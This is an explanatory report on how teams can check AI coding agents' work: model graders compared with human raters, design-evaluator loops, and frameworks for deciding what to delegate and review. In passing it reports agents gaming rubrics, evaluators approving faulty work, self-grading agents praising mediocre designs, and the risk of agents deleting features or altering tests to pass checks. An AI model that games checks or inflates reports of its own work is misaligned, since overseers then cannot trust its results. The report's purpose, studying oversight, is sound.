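A 1440 × 900 screenshot has 1,296,000 pixels, so a comparison with a tolerance of 0.1% allows 1,296 to differ. A 24 × 24 warning icon covers 576 pixels and could disappear without failing the comparison. But one extra line of text at the top moves everything below it, and the comparison fails even though the change is harmless. Screenshot comparison works best for parts of an application that should stay the same. If the request is to change how a page looks, someone has to supply a new reference image.

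That reference can be a designer's mock-up. In a course page, Anthropic recommends giving Claude the mock-up and a screenshot tool, then letting it build the page, take a screenshot, compare it with the mock-up and adjust, usually for two or three rounds. This can bring the page close to the mock-up, but a person has already decided how it should look.

### Agents that try out the application

Some faults appear only when somebody uses the page. A form may reject an entry without explanation, or a greyed-out button may not show what would enable it. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such faults. An agent plans what to try, then operates the page in a real browser. If it tries to stop before testing enough of the controls, the system sends it back with a list of what is missing. Its report must tie each finding to something that happened in the session.

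Wang and colleagues tested whether the reports were useful by having Claude Code use them to repair the pages and GPT-5.4-Mini score the results. The average score rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, depending on which of eight models wrote the reports. Scores for feedback to the user rose by 0.24 to 0.44 points, but scores for flow rose by only 0.03 to 0.12. This fits the idea that agents find missing messages more easily than a confusing order of steps, though the pages may have had less room to improve on flow.

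Agents also make mistakes in operating a page. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested whether AI systems could tell if a given task was possible on a website, using 502 cases. GPT-4.1 read only the code, while an agent called UI-TARS-1.5 used the site. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but they failed differently:

| | Tasks it approved that were impossible | Possible tasks it rejected |
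|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 28% | 10% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the site | 18% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 gave many of its false passes to code that looked right but didn't run properly. The agent sometimes failed to navigate the site and wrongly reported that the site was at fault.

### How often do model graders agree with people?

A model grader can give a verdict on questions that no fixed program can settle, but the verdict is useful only if it resembles what people would say. Several studies have compared the two:

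- For *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each chose between two versions of an interface 600 times.
- Li and colleagues asked experts which of two websites was better, or whether they were equally good.
- Deng and colleagues had three designers score each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour and layout. They kept the ratings of 44 designers after removing seven who had given every page the same extreme score.
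- *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared experts' and models' verdicts on suggested improvements.
- *WebMMU* (2025) had people and a model rate pages that AI had built from mock-ups.

In the table, kappa and alpha measure agreement, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance. A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rank the pages in the same order.

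| Study | Sample | People with one another | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DesignPref* | 600 pairs per designer | 62.4% (alpha 0.25) | Not compared here |
| Li and colleagues | 654 pairs | 84.6% | 70.3% (GPT-4.1) |
| Deng and colleagues | 1,395 pages | Alpha 0.37 | Rank correlation 0.57 (GPT-5.4) |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations* | Not given | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.59 (GPT-5.5) |
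| *WebMMU* | 100 pages | Not given | Rank correlation 0.33 to 0.46 |

The designers' 62.4% agreement is low, because two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.25. On login screens and media players, they agreed only 54% to 57% of the time. Li and colleagues' experts probably agreed more often because they also judged whether the websites worked, and because they had a written rubric. In a trial of the rubric, agreement rose from 65% to 92% when ties were counted, but only from 91.3% to 95.5% when they weren't. The rubric therefore mainly helped people agree when two websites were equally good.

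GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs when given only screenshots, 69.6% when given only code, and 70.3% when given both. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two websites, its choice changed on about one pair in six.

Comparisons between models and people can unfairly favour the model. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies often compare a model with the median or majority view of several people, which is steadier than any one person's view, but compare people only with each other. A fairer test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the median of the rest. GPT-5.5's 0.59 came from a comparison with a majority vote, so the true gap from the experts' 0.72 is probably larger.

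GPT-5.4 may rank Deng and colleagues' pages about as well as a single designer. A rough calculation from the designers' consistency suggests that one more designer's scores would correlate at about 0.48 with the average of the other three, compared with 0.57 for the model. But GPT-5.4 scored the pages 0.81 points too high on average, so a pass mark of 4 would let through many pages that designers rate close to 3. The researchers removed this bias by adjusting the model's scores to match designers' ratings, and a team with enough ratings of its own could do the same.

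A grader can rank whole pages reasonably well and still miss a specific fault. When Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged pages, for example by disturbing the spacing, two Qwen models left the overall scores unchanged in 83.5% and 86.4% of cases. Such a grader would be poor at catching an agent that has made a good page slightly worse.

### Grading code quality

People disagree about code readability as much as they do about interface design. He and colleagues used ratings of 124 short pieces of Java code by nine computer science students, whose agreement was only 0.23. Agreement rose to 0.40 when each student was compared with the median of the other eight. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 against the students' median, well below the students' own 0.40.

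Two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model did much better, at 0.52 and 0.46, which is statistically no different from the students. Neither was reliable on other tasks. People rated how well 400 commit messages, the short notes that describe code changes, explained the reason for each change. One person's agreement with the rest was 0.78, while the two systems scored 0.37 and −0.04. The research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also found that graders' verdicts on code depend on the model, task type and prompt wording.

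Model graders agree with people far more when they answer narrow questions. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues gave model graders yes-or-no items written by engineers, such as whether a refactoring had moved a duplicated piece of code into a shared package. The graders had to check only whether the described change was present, not whether it was a good idea. Across 200 gradings, three models agreed with people at kappas of 0.78 to 0.88. When one model graded 510 items five times each, it gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them.

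These questions are easier because the engineers have already made the difficult judgement. They decided that the code belonged in a shared package, and the model only checks whether it is there. Three experts reviewed the items, and the researchers dropped any that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

Teams can break down code quality in the same way. *MathlibPR* (2026) uses separate questions to grade contributions to a library of formal mathematics on naming, documentation, the organisation of each file, the placement of new code and its dependencies on other files. Its grader can also return "uncertain", which would let a team send doubtful cases to a person.

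### How well do agents build interfaces?

Agents are better at repairing a known visual fault than at designing an attractive page. Deng and colleagues made 660 test cases by damaging web pages in up to 13 controlled ways, so that a program could check whether each repair worked. Claude Opus 5 repaired 75.6% of the cases without changing too much else. It succeeded in 86% of cases with one fault and 52% of cases with many.

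It was much worse at explaining what was wrong. It picked out the damaged version 91% of the time when shown both the good and the damaged one, but it correctly named every kind of fault and marked every location in only 24.7% of cases. Some models also repaired pages mostly from the code, so a successful repair doesn't show that a model can see what a designer sees. Kimi-K3's success rate, for example, fell only from 57.3% to 53.8% when it couldn't see the page.

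The models then built pages from written descriptions, and GPT-5.4 graded the pages, with the adjustment for its generous scoring. The seven leading models averaged between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5. Kimi-K3 had the highest average and won 79.5% of its comparisons with other models, but 3.18 is still not a high score. Letting the models revise their work in Claude Code did not consistently help. These averages may understate the differences between models, because adjusting a noisy grader's scores to match people's tends to pull them towards the middle.

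### Anthropic's separate design evaluator

In a 2026 account from Anthropic, an employee describes an attempt to make Claude design better web pages by giving it a critic:

1. One agent builds a page from a short request.
2. A second agent opens the page with Playwright, clicks through it, takes screenshots, scores it and writes a critique.
3. The first agent either improves the design or starts again in a different style.

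This repeats 5 to 15 times and can take four hours. The evaluator scores the design on coherence, originality, the soundness of details such as spacing and contrast, and whether users can find what they need. Coherence and originality count for more because Claude already did well on the other two. The employee chose these weights and gave the evaluator scored examples so that its scores would match the employee's preferences.

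Designs generally improved over the rounds, but the employee sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first version, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was better than what Claude produced without the criteria. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the agent what good design meant, which a team can do without a grader. A line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike.

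Anthropic then used the same idea for whole applications, with an evaluator that tested features as well as appearance. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but explained them away as minor and approved the work. After several rounds of changes to its instructions, it reported specific bugs that the builder could fix. But in a program for making video games, it missed that users had to create characters and objects before they could fill a level, and that there were no on-screen instructions to do so. The employee discovered this by using the program.

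The account describes one person's experience, without a blind comparison or a count of errors. It still shows why the evaluator should be a separate agent, since agents asked to grade their own designs confidently praised mediocre work.

### Will better graders make taste checkable?

One view is that taste seems uncheckable only because graders are still poor. In the study of suggested improvements, kappa rose from 0.48 with GPT-5.4 to 0.59 with GPT-5.5. *InsightPro* (2026), which looked at a different kind of work, found that GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57).

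Taste could be checked automatically even though designers disagree, because a grader could learn to predict their average score, which is much more reliable than any one designer's. Deng and colleagues measured a reliability of roughly 0.37 for one designer's score and 0.64 for the average of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten would reach about 0.85.

The opposing view is that a rubric only records its author's taste. The *DesignPref* figures support this, because a grader that copied one designer perfectly would agree with another only about 62% of the time. Documentation has the same problem, since the project maintainers who spent 30 minutes to an hour on each rubric for *DoGBench* (2026) had different priorities.

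Agents can also game a rubric, as they do tests. Anthropic's criteria marked down purple gradients over white cards as a sign of AI-made design, and an agent could avoid the penalty just by making the gradient green. The studies above did not measure how often this happens. But as with a test the agent can see, a high score is weaker evidence of good design once the agent has revised its work to earn it.

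Both views are partly right because they concern different questions. Better graders can probably predict what most designers would think of a page, and that may be enough for a routine form. But they can't determine whether a particular team wants its product to look like everyone else's. Some qualities are also easier to write down than others. In *TASTE* (2026), designers agreed about twice as well on whether lettering matched a written description as on whether colours went well together, though agreement was low on both.

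A team that shares a style can still gain a lot by writing it down. Members of the Claude Code team keep design guidelines in a file, and Anthropic says they have Claude check interface changes against it. This lets the team check consistency automatically, but the people who edit the file still choose the style.

### Turning "make the settings page clearer" into checks

Suppose a settings page lists 24 options in one column, with a Save button at the bottom. No program can test whether a new version is clearer, so someone first has to find out what confuses people. Support staff report that users can't find the option to stop the weekly email, that some leave without saving, and that nobody understands an option called "digest mode".

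| Problem | Possible check | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't find the email option | A browser test confirms that it is visible without scrolling, under a heading that includes "Email" | Whether users would look under that heading |
| Users leave without saving | A browser test changes an option, tries to leave and expects a warning | Whether options should save automatically instead |
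| Nobody understands "digest mode" | A model grader answers yes or no: does the description say what users will receive and how often? | Whether users understand the description |
| The redesign might cause new faults | Browser tests confirm that all 24 options still work, an accessibility checker scans the page, and screenshots confirm that other pages look the same | Whether the new page looks good |

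The test of all 24 options matters because an agent could otherwise simplify the page by deleting some. Even if every check passes, the page may still be confusing. A more direct test is to ask a few people who have never seen the page to turn off the weekly email, and count how many succeed. An agent could try the same task, but it can read the whole page at once, while a person skims and may give up.

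The checks also limit what the agent can suggest. If hardly anyone uses digest mode, the clearest page might omit it, but that page would fail the test that requires all 24 options.

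## How should someone decide whether to hand over a task?

The decision to give a task to an agent should depend not only on whether an automatic check exists, but also on how long a person needs to judge the work and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do. A person should keep a task that has good tests if a mistake that slips past them would do serious harm. An agent can take a task that has no tests if a person can judge the result at a glance or throw it away.

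### Exceptions in both directions

| Task | Automatic check | Why the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Change how users log in | Tests with right and wrong passwords | A stranger who gets in will not report the fault |
| Change how refunds work | Tests of the amount refunded | If a server sends the same request twice, the customer may get two refunds |
| Delete old accounts | Tests on a few invented accounts | Real accounts may have missing dates, and the deletion may be permanent |
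| Fix a production incident | The alarm stops | A restart can silence the alarm and erase the evidence of its cause |
| Draft a help page | Few | Someone who knows the product can read it in a few minutes |
| Build a prototype | None | The team can discard it after trying it |
| Straighten an icon | None | Anyone can see whether it is straight |

A team that followed the rule literally would hand over the first four tasks and keep the last three. GitHub advises nearly the opposite for Copilot. It suggests starting with simpler work, such as bugs, changes to interface features, test coverage, documentation, accessibility and technical debt (old shortcuts that make code harder to change). GitHub says users may want to keep production-critical problems, incidents, anything that involves security, personal data or authentication, ambiguous tasks, large changes that need a consistent design, and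 tasks they want to learn from. Even a perfect test suite would be no reason to delegate a task the developer wants to learn from, because the developer learns by doing the work.

GitHub gives no data to support these lists, and sorting tasks by topic is crude. Fixing a typo on a login page would count as authentication work, even though it doesn't change how users are authenticated. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) argues that a payment refactoring with strong tests and an easy rollback can justify more autonomy than a documentation task with no authoritative source to check it against.

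Maintainers seem especially wary of agents' security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that the merge rate for agents' security changes was 15.8 percentage points lower than for their other changes, compared with a gap of 4.3 points for people's changes. But among small and medium-sized changes, security work was merged about as often as other work, so size may explain part of the agents' gap.

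### Can the team notice a mistake and undo it?

PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from a company that sells tools to software teams, sorts tasks with two questions:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone | The agent does the work, but it must pass a further safety check before merging |
| **Hard to check** | A person reviews and merges every change | A person does the work with the agent's help |

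A PostHog engineer used an agent to rewrite the program that interprets every database query at the company. The engineer barely read the new code, because another program could check its output. But a mistake could have affected every query, so PostHog first ran the new version in shadow mode, where it processed real queries while users still got answers from the old one. The company then switched over in stages.

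PostHog also claims that the answer depends only on the task and has nothing to do with the model. This goes too far, because the share of passing changes that are right depends partly on how often the agent gets the work right. *I still care about the code* weighs the chance of an error, its impact and the chance of catching it. These three can go into a rough formula for the value of a review:

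average time saved by a review = w × c × L

The average time a review saves is the share of changes that pass the automatic checks but are wrong, times the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, times the time lost if nobody does. Suppose 1% of passing login changes are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the faults, and a missed fault wastes 200 hours. A review then saves an hour on average, so a 30-minute review is worth doing. Now suppose 10% of help pages contain a mistake that takes ten minutes to correct later, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. A review then saves less than a minute on average, so it is the login change that needs a review, even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong.

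Undoing a code change may not undo its effects. A team can restore the old code in minutes, but this won't bring back deleted records, unsend emails or make a leaked password secret again.

An agent can also do damage before anyone merges its work, because it runs commands and reads files as it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading files that hold secrets. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Developers who review code carefully were not significantly better, with 61% doing the same. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since many actions are routine. But in an unattended run nobody may be there to approve anything, so the team has to limit in advance what the agent can reach.

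### A procedure for one task

1. State what would count as done. GitHub recommends a clear description of the problem, complete acceptance criteria and directions about which files to change. If nobody can write the criteria yet, ask the agent for a plan or a few prototypes first.
2. Find or write the check, and make sure the agent can run it.
3. Confirm that the check fails now and would catch a plausible wrong answer. Run it on the current code, then write a lazy fix on purpose and run it again. If the lazy fix passes, add another case. In an upgrade or a refactoring, the tests should pass both before and after, so break the relevant behaviour on purpose instead and see whether a test fails.
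4. List what the check does not cover.
5. Ask how an undetected error would surface and whether the team could undo it. Write down who would notice, how soon, and what damage would remain after restoring the old code.
6. Choose how much human attention the change needs.

| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Merge on green | The check covers nearly everything that matters, and any error would show quickly and be easy to undo |
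| Take a short look | A person can judge the gaps in a few minutes, and a missed error would do limited harm |
| Work alongside the agent | The request is still unclear, or an error could stay hidden or do lasting harm |

If the team plans to merge once the checks pass, it should also confirm that the agent has not changed the tests. When two rows seem to fit a kind of task that the team has not delegated before, the more cautious row is the better default.

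A brief review can give false confidence. spinellis.gr's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that a programmer working on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it to make progress, whereas a reviewer can approve a change they don't understand once it has passed CI. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved agents' code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

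The list from step 4 helps because it gives the reviewer specific questions to answer. "Does this still log people out after an hour?" is easier to answer than "Is this change all right?" If the change is too large for the reviewer to answer such questions in a few minutes, the team should split it or work alongside the agent.

### When is it worth writing a check first?

Writing a check can turn a task that needs supervision into one that an agent can do alone. Suppose a report sometimes shows the wrong total. Once someone has worked out one correct total by hand and put it in a test, the agent can search for the fault by itself. Delegation saves time if:

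time to describe the task + time to write the check + time to review < time to do the task by hand

If finding and fixing a fault would take a person three hours, a test that takes 15 minutes to write is worthwhile. Changing the label on a button takes two minutes by hand, but writing a browser test for it might take 20. The team should skip that test and either make the change by hand or let an agent make it and look at the result. A check that takes longer than making one change by hand can still save time if it covers many similar changes. For example, one search for an old function name can check a rename in 40 files.

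Developers already make this comparison. Wu and colleagues found that 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. One said they probably wouldn't use it for a task that takes less than ten minutes. Another praised it for any work that takes much less effort to validate than to create.

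When a task's output can be checked exactly, a script can sometimes do the task instead of an agent. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes an agent that was supposed to forward only critical security alerts to a company's chat but kept including less serious ones, even after repeated changes to its instructions. Every alert already stated its severity, so a script that could check the agent's messages could also filter the alerts itself. A script now does the filtering and has worked every time. The agent still finds out who should fix each problem, which is a less exact task.

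### Three tasks

The first task is a bug in a parser, a program that splits text into meaningful parts. An address book imports contacts from a file whose columns are separated by commas. The parser also splits names at commas inside quotation marks, so "Smith, Ana" ends up in two columns. The work is done when quoted names stay whole and ordinary rows still import correctly. Someone writes the first of these tests:

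```python
assert parse('"Smith, Ana",42') == ["Smith, Ana", "42"]
assert parse('"Smith, Ana, Dr",42') == ["Smith, Ana, Dr", "42"]
```

It fails on the current code, as it should. A lazy fix would split at every comma and then join any piece that starts with a quotation mark to the next piece. This passes the first test but breaks on a name with two commas, so you need the second test too. The tests still don't cover quotation marks or line breaks inside a name.

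If the program shows a preview before importing and keeps the original file, users will see a fault and can import again after a fix, so the team can merge the change once the automatic checks pass. If the same parser silently loads amounts into customers' bills, a fault could go unnoticed for months, so a person should review the change and compare the old and new results on real files.

The second task is to upgrade a login library. The existing CI tests pass before and after the upgrade, so the team breaks the code on purpose to find out which faults the tests detect. A test fails when the code accepts any password, but all of them pass when it accepts expired sessions. The tests would therefore still pass if the new version kept users logged in for 30 days instead of an hour. They may also miss changes to password-reset links or to the limit on failed login attempts.

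Users will complain within minutes if they can't log in, but not if they stay logged in too long. Going back to the old version may also fail if the new one has converted stored passwords to a format the old one can't read. For a major upgrade, someone who understands the login system should work alongside the agent, read the release notes, decide on each changed setting and add a test for expired sessions. The upgrade should go to a few staff accounts first.

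A small security patch is different, because waiting leaves a known vulnerability open. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes a plan in which an agent writes such patches and a person reviews each one before it deploys automatically. A quick review is reasonable if the patch changes only a few lines. PostHog lists dependency updates among the tasks agents can do without supervision, but that category includes libraries as different as one that handles logins and one that draws charts.

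The third task is to redesign an error message. When a bank declines a card, a shop displays "Error 402: operation failed". The new message should tell customers what happened, whether they have paid and what to do next. A browser test can confirm that a message appears and fits on a phone screen, but not that it is clear.

A person can read a two-sentence error message in ten seconds, so the team can ask the agent for three versions and pick one. The reviewer needs to know how payments work, because a clear message such as "Your payment failed, please try again" will lead some customers to pay twice if it appears while the bank is still processing a payment. A short review is enough because the team can correct the wording in minutes and refund anyone who paid twice. Redesigning every error message in the shop would be a reason to work alongside the agent, since someone would first have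 to decide on a common style.

### How developers choose

Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). The table shows how many survey responses described each kind of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
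| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Page layout and styling | 9 | 4 |
| Fast code | 3 | 9 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

Documentation and prototypes rarely have a full set of checks, yet no respondent called them unsuitable. The answers on high-stakes work fit the opposite exception, where a task can have checks and still be unsuitable, since developers avoided such work for its small room for error. Checks still helped with some work, and one respondent found an agent highly effective at fixing a bug when there was a failing test to point it to. The counts come from open-ended answers, so they reflect what respondents thought to mention, not how often agents succeeded. The researchers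 recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub, which probably attracted enthusiasts, yet no respondent considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work.

Anthropic's staff gave similar reasons in August 2025. They delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that required taste. In a survey of 132 employees, more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Many said the boundary kept changing. The models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

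A year later, the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed still gave agents more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. About half gave them a lot of autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But the kind of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in their answers, while differences between developers explained 27.6%, so many developers may rely more on habit than on the task. The other 70% is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers differing over which kinds of work should get more autonomy.

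The survey also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted firm limits on it, and 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo mistakes. When reviewing agents' code, only 38% said they relied on automated tests or CI, while 63% compared the result with the requirements. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) found that agents did more of the work in 2026 than in 2025 but that people remained accountable for it.

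### How often do projects merge agents' work without human review?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on pull requests collected from 2,860 GitHub projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

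Projects that skipped reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. For people's work, the rate varied only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects save their attention for the riskier changes. But a test with a wrong expected answer can let faulty changes through for years, even though users never run the test itself.

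Another study shows how much the choice of projects matters. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not. Many of the recorded reviews came only from other AI systems, so just 16% of the pull requests had a recorded review by a person. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the shares with a human review were almost equal, 30% for agents and 31% for people. Some of these reviews were thin, since about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work in those projects were instructions to an AI tool. But a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because the person who assigned the task may have read the code before the agent opened the pull request.

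That person's role also affects what counts as an independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that, averaged across projects, the person who had started the agent was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests. Someone else took part in about 25%, compared with 48% for people's pull requests. If the agent counts as the author, about 65% of its work had an independent review, a higher share than for people's work, but this falls to about 25% if the agent counts as a tool. For a login change, it is safer to count only reviews by someone else, because a person who misunderstood the request when writing it may make the same mistake when reviewing the result.

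Agents' work can also stall because nobody takes responsibility for merging it. In five projects that Qi and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 95% of pull requests that someone other than the author had approved, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Without such approval, they merged 61% of people's pull requests but only 12% of agents'. Most of the unapproved human pull requests went in because their authors merged them.

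Even an approval may not mean that a person has read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that GitHub's review agent can approve pull requests, while Anthropic's review agents only comment on them. A team that wants a person to look briefly at the code should therefore require approval from a person.
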